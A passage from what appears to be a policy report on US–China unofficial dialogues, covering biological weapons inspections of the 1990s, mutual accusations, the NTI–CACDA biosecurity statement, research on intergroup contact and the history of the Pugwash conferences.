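| December 1991 | Soviet | Three American sites once used for weapons work, and a vaccine contractor | Derelict storage bunkers and filling lines from before 1969 |
| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk, and institutes at Pokrov and Obolensk | Hardened production buildings, test chambers and space for filling weapons |
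| February and March 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and an animal disease laboratory in the United States, and a drug company in Liverpool | Remains of a 1940s anthrax plant at one Pfizer site, and no banned work in Liverpool |

Kelly took part in all of these visits. Long negotiations before the first visit had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories, supposedly because of quarantine. At another institute, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts claimed sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

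The visitors could see through much of this because Pasechnik had already told them what to look for. Alibek, who defected in 1992, later confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived them. Even so, Kelly writes that the visits did not produce a "smoking gun".

Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and that September the three governments agreed on further visits. They also planned to cooperate on biodefence, exchange scientists and convert old weapons plants. Only the visits to non-military sites took place, because the governments were soon arguing over access to military laboratories. Rules agreed in 1994 limited each visit to two days. Russian officials also used legal definitions of a "site" to keep visitors out of neighbouring buildings.

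The Russians demanded visits in return. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before the company would admit the Russian team. The visit angered other drug companies too, and Kelly believes their reaction contributed to the American rejection of BWC inspections in 2001. The Russians also suspected Evans Medical in Liverpool of making anthrax, but it had only packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War, and it answered their questions without much difficulty.

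The meetings ended after 1995. The three governments had more promising business with one another, and none was determined enough to continue. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the talks and got no answer. Western inspectors never saw the military laboratories.

The visits mostly confirmed American and British suspicions, and the obstruction created new ones. This was a success in one sense, because their suspicions were correct. Kelly also thinks the process encouraged Yeltsin's admission, and some Biopreparat sites dismantled equipment or changed their work. But the process did not establish that the programme had ended, and Western experts still disagreed afterwards about whether it was active. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

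Presidents and prime ministers backed these visits, which also had the benefit of information from two defectors and access to some of the suspected buildings. An unofficial US–China dialogue has none of these advantages, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to settle what the Trilateral Process could not.

### What Washington and Beijing accuse each other of

During the Korean War, between 1951 and 1953, China, the Soviet Union and North Korea accused the United States of using biological weapons. CISSM (2013) calls these charges fraudulent, citing documents from the Soviet Central Committee that explained the fraud.

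The United States sets out its complaint against China in the State Department's annual reports on arms control compliance. In reports from the early 2020s, the department judged that China had run an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and said it could not tell whether China had eliminated it. It also raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes, but did not conclude that China was making biological weapons at the time. China says it has never had an offensive programme, so it can't show that it dismantled one without contradicting itself. This makes the American question about elimination almost impossible to answer.

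Chinese officials direct their suspicion at American laboratories. During the pandemic they called for an investigation of Fort Detrick, the army's biodefence centre in Maryland. In March 2022, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries, and repeated Russian claims about laboratories in Ukraine. Washington says it was helping Ukraine with public health and the safe storage of pathogens.

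That September, Russia took its claims to a formal meeting of BWC members, which ended without agreement (Arms Control Law, *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, 2022). Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, and China was the only other member to vote for one.

The two governments also blame each other for the lack of inspections. Chinese diplomats often point out that the United States rejected them in 2001. But according to *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002), China had earlier been among the countries that resisted moving the negotiations into their final phase. It became one of the countries keenest to resume them only after the Americans walked away.

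The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has made suspicion harder to dispel. American intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but they have disagreed about whether it came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, judged with low confidence that an accident was more likely. In April the White House published a web page blaming a laboratory in Wuhan. Later that month the Chinese government issued a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared in the United States first.

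An accident during civilian research would not break the Biological Weapons Convention, but the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 gives each government a reason to treat questions about its laboratories as an attack. Advisers to the World Health Organization reported in June 2025 that China had still not provided much of the information they wanted, including genetic sequences from early patients. A government hiding an accident might withhold this information, and so might one that expected its critics to use anything it released against it.

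### Could an American lead in AI add to the suspicion?

Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, thinks competition over AI could make China more suspicious of American biology. NTI published his article, *Trump-Xi Summit*, on 24 September 2026, as the two presidents met.

Paxton starts with the difficulty of judging intent. A country may want a biological weapon for reasons such as security, prestige or an agency's independence, and these form long before laboratory work begins. Ovchinnikov's campaign fits this description well. The AI company Anthropic has had a similar problem with individual users. To judge whether someone asking its model about dangerous biology meant harm, it considered the pathogen and clues such as the person's country, institution and attempts to hide their identity. In one case the model gave the user information because the research was explicitly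 about weakening a pathogen.

Governments have to make similar guesses about each other. Paxton points out that prominent Americans want to keep the country's lead in AI and deny China the technology's benefits. Some also say AI has a 10% to 25% chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both messages may conclude that a rival is trying to get sole control of something extremely dangerous. Drawing on Jervis, Paxton argues that suspicion in one area tends to spread to others, so Beijing might also become more suspicious of American intentions in biology.

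He writes that this "might" happen, and he doesn't cite any Chinese officials who have reasoned this way. Chinese officials were also accusing American laboratories well before the current competition over AI. But if he is right that Beijing's view of those laboratories depends partly on chip controls and speeches about winning the AI race, biosecurity experts can address only part of its suspicion by explaining biodefence research better. The two presidents agreed at the summit to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

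### What Chinese and American biologists have agreed

Experts from the two countries have worked together during this quarrel. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. The guidelines give scientists and their institutions ten principles, covering subjects such as training, managing research risks and taking care over what to publish. They grew out of a Chinese proposal for a code of conduct under the BWC.

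The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines, and China has promoted them abroad. But they are voluntary, and BWC members did not endorse them at their 2022 review conference. The guidelines are meant for scientists who might cause harm through carelessness or help someone else cause harm. A code of conduct is unlikely to stop a scientist whose government has ordered him to make a weapon.

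The talks between NTI and CACDA started three years later. At the second meeting, in January 2025, participants discussed how to spread good practice in screening orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. NTI reported that participants were interested in working together on oversight and safeguards, but announced no specific proposals.

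The Beijing session in November 2025 produced more. In the joint statement that followed, NTI and CACDA called for:

- closer cooperation to stop non-state actors, such as terrorists, from misusing biology
- joint assessments of new risks, including those from AI
- investment in safeguards for AI tools used in biology
- mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws
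- shared standards for overseeing dual-use research
- rules to prevent "mirror life"
- training and exchanges for younger specialists

Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has made such organisms, but scientists fear that immune systems might not recognise them. The statement says that nobody should ever make them.

The call for mandatory screening is the clearest sign of progress, because ten months earlier the group had been discussing best practices. The statement also gives officials in both countries something they can quote without seeming to adopt a foreign idea. But it is addressed to "the international community", so it gives neither government a specific task or deadline. Only the two co-chairs signed it, and NTI says the participants came from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations.

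### Has either government changed a rule?

The American government began tightening DNA screening before these talks could have influenced it. President Biden ordered new standards in October 2023, and the White House published them in April 2024, the month of the first NTI–CACDA meeting. Under these standards, researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. The joint statement goes further, since a mandatory rule would presumably also cover people who pay with their own money.

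In May 2025, after the group's second meeting, President Trump ordered officials to revise those standards and find ways to enforce them. The order came out of a domestic argument about risky research, and it also cut off federal money for dangerous experiments on pathogens in China and other "countries of concern". If the dialogue influenced the order at all, it did not make US policy towards China more cooperative.

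China's national Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021, three years before the NTI–CACDA talks began. NTI does not name any American or Chinese law or regulation that changed because of its meetings. This doesn't rule out an influence on later rules, since the joint statement is recent and officials may take an idea from a dialogue without saying so. To show that the talks changed a rule, someone would need to trace a proposal from the talks to the officials who wrote the rule, and show that those officials weren't already planning the same thing.

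### Does a focus on terrorists avoid the real dispute?

NTI and CACDA have chosen a subject on which both governments can want the same thing. A terrorist whose order an American company refused could try a Chinese one, so screening works better if both countries require it. The governments can agree on this without settling what happened in Wuhan or at Fort Detrick. Cooperation also has some public support in the United States, where nearly 80% of registered voters in a poll that NTI helped commission said it was in the national security interest to work with China on catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism.

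But the joint statement leaves out state weapons programmes, the BWC, military laboratories and the origin of COVID-19. Screening would do little to reassure either government about the other, because a state that wanted a biological weapon could make its own DNA or exempt its own laboratories from the rules. Even if Beijing adopted every measure on the list, the State Department would still not know whether China had once had a weapons programme and got rid of it.

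Suspicion between the governments can also limit cooperation against terrorists. Companies in the two countries would catch more dangerous orders if they told each other about customers they had refused. But they might have to share lists of worrying genetic sequences or details of the research a customer claimed to be doing. An official who suspects the other country of making weapons may not want either of these shared.

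The proposal for common standards on dual-use research addresses the dispute between the states most directly. If the standards covered military as well as civilian laboratories, each government would have to decide who reviews its riskiest experiments and how much to tell the other about them. The experts could start by comparing what the two countries already disclose about biodefence in their BWC declarations, and asking what a government with no weapons programme could add without revealing military or commercial secrets.

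## Does meeting the other side make people less suspicious?

Meeting people from another group usually makes someone slightly less prejudiced against that group. There is much less evidence that it makes experts or officials less suspicious of a rival government, and asking people to imagine the rival's point of view can make them more hawkish. Ken Alibek became less suspicious after visiting Pine Bluff, but probably more because of the dust and the old notebook he saw there than because he spent time with his American hosts.

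### What contact theory requires

Many conveners and funders of dialogues rely on contact theory, although Founders Pledge does not. The theory grew out of American research on race in the 1940s and 1950s. One study found that the more voyages white merchant seamen made with Black sailors, the more positive their racial attitudes became. Another compared two housing projects in Newark, where Black and white tenants lived in separate buildings, with two in New York, where they lived in the same buildings. White women in the mixed buildings thought more highly of their Black neighbours.

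In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed four conditions under which contact between groups should reduce prejudice: the groups have equal status when they meet, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and the authorities, the law or custom support the contact. He did not expect casual contact to help, and warned that it could mean "the more contact the more trouble".

A US–China dialogue meets some of these conditions quite well. Organisers try to match the delegations' ranks, which should help give them equal status. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, describes an experiment in Mexico by Greene and colleagues that suggests equal status is worth seeking. Political opponents worked in pairs on a ten-minute task. Some pairs learned that both partners' answers would count equally towards a reward, and others that only one partner's would count. Both arrangements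 made people more tolerant at first, but only the effect of equal status lasted. Cai Cuihong's insistence that Washington should not define the rules alone may therefore affect a meeting's atmosphere as well as its results.

Delegates who draft a glossary or a testing standard together are also cooperating, at least while they do it. Ghosh (2023) randomly assigned Hindu workers in a West Bengal factory to mixed or all-Hindu teams. Working with Muslims tended to improve the Hindus' attitudes only on tasks that needed close coordination, although the mixed teams were less productive on those tasks. Delegates who take turns reading out prepared statements coordinate very little, so their meetings may do less to improve attitudes.

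The other two conditions are harder to meet. The delegations share a goal when they discuss accidents or terrorists, but not when they discuss chip controls or Taiwan. Both governments allow the meetings but also tell their own people to regard the other country as the main danger. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College study, notes that the American secretary of war calls China the "pacing threat", while the Chinese government calls the United States the "strong enemy".

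### How much difference contact makes

The best-known evidence for contact theory is *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), which combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94% of the samples, people who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was −0.215, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that prejudice falls in a straight line as contact rises.

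That correlation is real but modest. Differences in contact would account for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice (0.215² ≈ 0.046). If contact and prejudice both follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with more contact than average are less prejudiced than average, compared with 43% of people with less contact.

The correlation also doesn't show that contact caused the difference, because tolerant people may seek out other groups and prejudiced people may avoid them. Pettigrew and Tropp accept that this happens but cite earlier work suggesting that contact affects prejudice more than prejudice affects contact. They also found larger effects in the more rigorous studies.

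Random assignment deals with this problem better because people can't choose whom they meet, but only 5% of the 515 studies used it. In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) therefore looked only for randomised studies that measured results at least a day after contact began, and found 27. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread).

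That would be a large effect, but Paluck and colleagues had reasons to doubt it. Bigger studies tended to find smaller effects, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished. For three of the studies, researchers had published their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The average effect in those three studies was 0.016, which is close to zero.

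Thirteen of the 27 studies were of university students, and no study of racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25. A retired general or a senior professor at Tsinghua has had much longer than a student to form a view of the other side.

Lowe's review fills part of this gap. It covers 41 experiments with almost 40,000 participants, and in about half of the experiments, the participants' average age was over 25. Lowe included only experiments that researchers had registered in advance, and counted only the outcomes those researchers had named as most important. The table shows how far each average effect would move a person who starts out more tolerant than 50 out of 100 people.

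| Review | Evidence | Average, in standard deviations | Person ends up more tolerant than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | 67 in 100 |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomised studies | 0.39 | 65 in 100 |
| Paluck and colleagues | The three with analysis plans | 0.016 | 51 in 100 |
| Lowe | Registered experiments that isolate the effect of contact | 0.08 | 53 in 100 |

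The first row assumes that contact caused the whole difference, which surveys can't establish.

The in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions had slightly smaller effects than the rest, and Lowe estimates that about a quarter of such programmes would make relations worse. In experiments that deliberately varied one condition, like the one in Mexico, that condition did tend to help, so the conditions may be useful but not sufficient.

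Online contact had effects about a quarter of a standard deviation larger than in-person contact. This conflicts with the view of nearly all the dialogue organisers who spoke to Founders Pledge, who said that delegates have to meet face to face. But six of the seven online experiments involved supporters of opposing political parties, and most used only text messages. The effects may have been larger because typing to a stranger makes people less anxious, or because participants guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

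### Experiments among people divided by violence

In Iraq, after Islamic State had driven many Christians from their homes, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian amateur footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Six months after the experiment ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims than those from the all-Christian teams. The effect is very large and lasting for this kind of research.

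The effect of contact did not extend much beyond football. According to Lowe, Mousa found no detectable effect on whether players went to a mixed social event, visited a restaurant in Mosul or gave money to a mixed charity. Lowe found the same pattern within other experiments. Contact changed how people treated those they had met by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations more than it changed their attitude to the whole group, though only a few experiments allowed this comparison.

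Scacco and Warren (2018) offered 16 weeks of computer classes to poor Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria, and randomly made some classes mixed and others single-religion. Paluck and colleagues report that the mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. In games played for real money, men from mixed classes did discriminate less than men from single-religion classes, but this was because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more than those who took no class.

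The results from Lebanon were more confusing. Mousa and colleagues (2024) put Lebanese and Syrian young people into mixed or separate classes for a 12-week support programme. Two weeks after it ended, those from the mixed classes expressed less prejudice. But they were also five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The difference came mainly from the Lebanese participants, who may have felt they had already had enough contact.

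### Imagining how things look from the other side

If the US and China are caught in a security dilemma, people might become less suspicious just by understanding how their own side looks to the other, even if the delegates don't like each other. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* traces this idea from classic theories of international relations to the foreign policy of the last two Democratic administrations.

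Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, used a paired survey experiment on the Chinese and American publics to test the effect of taking the other side's perspective. They found signs of security dilemma thinking in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. Perspective taking changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them to favour escalation over cooperation. Kertzer and his colleagues conclude that scholars have overstated how much empathy helps.

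Abbe warns that perspective taking can make matters worse when people already feel threatened. For example, an American who believes that China intends to take Taiwan may imagine himself in Beijing and, because he is reasoning from his own fears, conclude that he would strike soon, before Taiwan's defences improved.

Explaining the security dilemma to people doesn't seem to reduce their suspicion much either. In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner reported from a visit to the Soviet Union that the Russians' distorted picture of America was "curiously similar" to the American picture of them. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested whether thinking about this kind of symmetry, among other things, would make people feel less threatened. In surveys in China and the United States in early 2020 and mid-2023, they prompted people to think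 about the two-sided nature of the dilemma, trade between the countries, nuclear weapons, or whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. None of these prompts easily reduced the feeling of threat.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier Chinese and American surveys and experiments, did find that perspective taking reduced support for escalation in the South China Sea. But the reduction had little to do with how people understood the security dilemma, and nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. So the effect of perspective taking probably depends on the dispute, the wording and people's existing beliefs.

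All of these surveys questioned ordinary citizens, and diplomats might react differently. But *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The survey results may therefore also apply to experts.

A better reason for hope is that delegates don't have to guess what the other side thinks. Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", which means looking for information about the other side's views and using it to test one's own assumptions, and notes that American observers tend to project their own point of view onto other people. A delegate can ask someone who has talked to Chinese officers how Beijing viewed an American naval patrol, which a survey respondent can only imagine. The answer comes from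 the other side, though it may be incomplete or untrue.

### Why a friendlier delegate may not mean a less suspicious government

Neither Paluck and colleagues nor Lowe found an experiment on delegates from rival states. Organisers and governments choose these delegates, who must also agree to attend, so many were probably willing to talk to the other side beforehand. If they seem open-minded after five meetings, they may have been open-minded before the first and attended for that reason.

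The people who would benefit most from a dialogue may be those who don't attend. Page-Gould and colleagues (2008) brought white and Latino students together for friendship-building sessions over three weeks. The sessions had little overall effect on whether students later started conversations across ethnic lines, but somewhat more effect among those who had scored high on a test of hidden prejudice. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that dialogue has less effect on people who already favour it.

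Prejudice also differs from strategic distrust. An American officer can enjoy dinner with a Chinese colleague, think well of Chinese people, and still worry, perhaps rightly, about the number of missiles China is building. In *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, an opinion article published by Security in Context, Van Jackson questions whether either country's intentions are defensive.

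People can also exaggerate threats for reasons that have little to do with prejudice. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy found that feeling their own state is powerful makes people see more threats, because it encourages them to rely on gut feelings and existing beliefs. If so, American and Chinese officials may be too suspicious partly because their countries are strong, and getting to know each other wouldn't reduce that part of their suspicion.

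A delegate who becomes less suspicious still has to influence other people. The political scientist H. D. Forbes concluded in 1997 that contact can cure individual prejudice but not group conflict. Pettigrew and Tropp reply that many social psychologists would dispute the distinction, because if enough individuals change their view of the other group, the group has changed too. That may be true of a mixed neighbourhood or an army, but it applies much less to dialogues in which 20 people from each country meet twice a year.

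A dialogue that makes even a few delegates less hawkish could affect policy if they later advise a president. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawkish advisers dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the presidents' own views. The study doesn't show that meeting foreigners makes advisers less hawkish.

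The adviser would still have to persuade a group. In the experiment reported in *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025), groups at first judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and they changed their minds less when they received new information. A delegate's report may therefore sway a committee less than it would sway any of its members alone.

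### Does personal trust help in a crisis?

Practitioners have a good reply to much of this. They need a delegate to know somebody in the other country who will answer a message during a crisis and say honestly what is happening. He doesn't have to feel warmly towards the country as a whole. Founders Pledge therefore thinks good hotels, business-class flights and evening drinks may be worth paying for, since they help attract senior people and get them to talk frankly.

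This argument fits the experiments better than the broader claim about prejudice does. Contact most clearly changed how people treated those they had met, and the Iraqi footballers were still training together six months later. But the players, unlike the delegates, were not asking their governments to rely on a teammate's word. The experiment also does not show that a friendship between delegates would survive a military confrontation, when each would be under pressure to support his own side.

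The main evidence from US–China relations is the scare of 2020, when the Pentagon learned of Chinese alarm partly through unofficial dialogues. This suggests that such dialogues can carry an urgent message, but not that they worked because of personal trust. Chinese officials may have used them simply because they were available, and the Pentagon could take the warning seriously without trusting whoever passed it on.

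Research on hurried decisions gives the practitioners some indirect support. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, in *Shooting from the Hip*, found that quick, intuitive thinking favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts by American officials. A message from a familiar contact might persuade officials to wait for more information before they act. But if first impressions matter as much in government as they did in the *Diplomacy by Committee* experiment, the message would have to arrive before officials agreed on what the other side was doing.

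## Did earlier back channels change what governments did?

Some earlier back channels probably changed what governments did, mostly when leaders already wanted an agreement. The best-supported case is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which followed years of argument between American scientists and Soviet colleagues with access to the Kremlin. American and Chinese nuclear experts have passed on information, and perhaps one urgent warning, through unofficial contacts, but there is little public evidence that these contacts changed either country's weapons policy.

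### The Pugwash conferences

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement, signed by Albert Einstein and other scientists, that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists, including four from the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. About 430 scientists had attended the Pugwash conferences by 1967. Like the members of today's Track 2 groups, they hoped to pass ideas quietly to governments. In 1995 the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had run it in its early years.

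British Pugwash (2025) lists five agreements that people have credited the Pugwash conferences with helping to bring about: the 1963 test ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. But a treaty doesn't always change what a government does. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons ban while it was expanding its germ weapons programme.

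### The black boxes and the test ban

Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences discussed a ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to police because an explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviets objected. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested instead using "black boxes," sealed seismic instruments that would record tremors without a foreign crew.

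In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy, offering to allow three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests everywhere except underground, so the stations were not needed.

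Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, is the clearest link between Pugwash and the American government. Paul Rubinson describes Wiesner's role in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a collection of Pugwash histories. After attending the second conference in 1958, Wiesner told President Eisenhower and his science advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. He went to the Moscow conference in 1960 and reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. In 1961 he became Kennedy's science adviser. He later wrote that his Soviet contacts had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban".

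Wiesner had an interest in believing this, but Founders Pledge notes that Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, also credited Pugwash with a breakthrough over the black boxes. Their testimony is good evidence that the idea helped the talks progress, but it doesn't show that the treaty depended on it.

Governments had other strong reasons to act. A 1954 American hydrogen bomb test had caused a radiation disaster, and people in many countries feared fallout. The Nuclear Museum also points to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 34 American senators proposed a resolution for a partial ban on nuclear tests at the end of May 1963. The American, Soviet and British leaders then exchanged public speeches, talks opened in Moscow on 15 July,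 and ministers signed the treaty on 5 August.

Scientists of equal standing also disagreed about how many inspections would prevent cheating, as Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who has studied Soviet policy, points out in Kraft and Sachse's volume. In his view, it was the public outcry over fallout that pushed governments to deal with it.

American participants also had influence only while a president wanted to listen. In 1960 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told a Pugwash organiser that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences". Kennedy was much more receptive, but Lyndon Johnson's administration cut many of the connections, partly because critics accused the group of communist sympathies. In 1964 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused to arrange the usual presidential greeting for a conference. At the next one Bernard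 Feld, a leading American member, took a more "establishment" line than he would have, because he thought the US government was testing the group.

### The treaty on missile defences

Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the ABM Treaty. In the early 1960s both superpowers were trying to build missiles that could shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. This looks purely defensive, but some American scientists thought it would make both countries less safe, for two reasons:

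- If one country built a defence, the other could respond by building enough extra warheads to overwhelm it.
- In a crisis, each side might be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only the weakened retaliation of a country that had already lost many of its missiles.

This argument was new to many Soviet scientists, and Soviet military planners still aimed to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming. According to Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on interviews and Soviet archives, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was apparently very sceptical of the American argument in January 1964. By the end of the year, after several informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him before and after believed those meetings had changed his mind.

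Much of the persuasion took place outside the main conferences. The idea for a smaller Soviet–American study group came up at the 1960 Moscow meeting, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 until 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, concludes that the scientists needed this smaller, more effective forum to use their expertise in politics. He credits the group and Pugwash together with a radical change in Moscow's position on missile defence.

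The link from the scientists to the Soviet leadership is harder to document, because there is very little record of what the scientists told the leaders directly. The Soviet participants did have personal and professional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister and the officials responsible for arms control. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against them, which caught the leaders' attention. Officials attended a meeting of the study group that December.

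By the time the two governments were negotiating, Soviet representatives were arguing that missile defences were destabilising. They may have believed it or just been repeating what they knew the Americans wanted to hear. American officials were also making the argument to them directly, so the Soviets didn't need Pugwash to learn of it.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington, and some of their own missile defence projects had failed. If their advisers had already decided that the technology would not work, they gave up little by signing, and the scientists' argument may not have mattered. The argument may have been decisive if the leaders still had hopes for missile defence. The surviving evidence is not enough to tell which was the case.

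The 1972 treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, and a later agreement cut this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It made later arms control talks easier but didn't end the competition in offensive weapons, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly.

The treaty gives only limited support to the claim that dialogue works by reducing suspicion. Neither government appears to have used Pugwash to reveal its plans for missile defences. The American scientists did win their Soviet colleagues' trust, which probably helped those colleagues take the argument for limits seriously. But the argument was that limits would be in the Soviet Union's own interest, which a Soviet leader could accept without trusting the United States any more than before.

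### How could outsiders influence a one-party state?

Evangelista argued that it was hard to win the Soviet general secretary's support for an idea, but that institutions in Moscow could do little to stop it once he supported it. Foreign scientists could therefore have more influence there than in a democracy, even though a democracy lets them talk to journalists, lobby politicians and join campaigns.

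He found an early example in the history of Pugwash. The Soviet Foreign Ministry preferred to work with peace organisations friendlier to communism. But Khrushchev overruled the ministry because Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist he had met and corresponded with, had convinced him that Pugwash was useful.

Soviet secrecy also made foreign contacts more valuable. Soviet moderates could not get basic figures on the balance of American and Soviet forces from their own government, so they relied on Western colleagues. When Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more open debate in the 1980s, the moderates already had information and proposals they could use.

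Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, tested the argument against the change in the Soviet system. In the 1980s, supporters of disarmament in several countries had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. After 1989 they could promote their ideas more freely in Moscow, but were less successful at getting the government to adopt them. This fits his theory well, since power was no longer so concentrated.

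Gorbachev supported part of this account. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarises Rubinson's survey of research on Pugwash, which reports that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a claim by the scientists, although Gorbachev may have overstated their influence out of politeness.

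Other scholars give more weight to the Soviet Union's economic problems. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that researchers have produced dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, including Evangelista's, but only a few basic accounts of those problems. A leader who could no longer afford an arms race would have had good reason to listen to scientists who wanted to end it. In that case, the scientists may have influenced which agreements he chose more than whether he wanted any.

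### Would the same thing work in Beijing?

Evangelista's argument could apply to China, because the Chinese system was modelled on the Soviet one and Xi Jinping has concentrated power in himself. If Xi accepted a proposal on AI or biosecurity, Chinese ministries and companies would find it hard to resist. But concentrated power only helps an idea the leader is willing to accept. Brezhnev wanted an agreement with Washington, and Gorbachev was looking for ways to reduce military spending. Xi has been rapidly expanding China's nuclear forces and wants China to depend less on foreign technology, so he would have to believe that restraint fits those aims or matters more than they do.

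A centralised government can also cut off a dialogue, as China did when it stopped attending Pugwash. Chinese foreign affairs officials selected the physicist Zhou Peiyuan to attend the early conferences, prepared him and debriefed him afterwards, which gave ideas an excellent route to the government. But by 1960 officials in Beijing had decided that Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash and that China could not steer it. Zhou endorsed this view, whatever he privately thought. After the Moscow conference that year, no Chinese delegation attended until 1985.

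Gordon Barrett, a historian of modern China, describes in Kraft and Sachse's volume how Pugwash members kept trying to restore contact, especially after China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. They were willing to drop the Pugwash name and meet privately. Dorothy Hodgkin, a British Nobel laureate with friends in China, visited in 1965 as part of a plan to restart the discussions, and the plan nearly succeeded. The Cultural Revolution began the following year. A few contacts survived because of personal trust, but the scientists could not resume the meetings without the government's permission.

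Chinese experts today also depend less on dialogues for information than Soviet scientists did. When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. Chinese AI researchers can read American papers, company reports and policy proposals online. A dialogue may still help them understand which arguments American officials take seriously, but it is less likely to be the only place they hear those arguments.

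Kubbig thought in 1996 that US–Chinese relations were strikingly similar to US–Soviet relations in the early 1960s. He recommended approaching the Chinese Foreign Ministry, partly because observers considered the foreign minister open to cooperation. If Evangelista is right, approaching the ministry may not be enough. The Soviet Foreign Ministry was an obstacle until Khrushchev intervened, and a Chinese diplomat who likes a proposal still has to get it to Xi.

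### The Oslo workshops and a study of mediation

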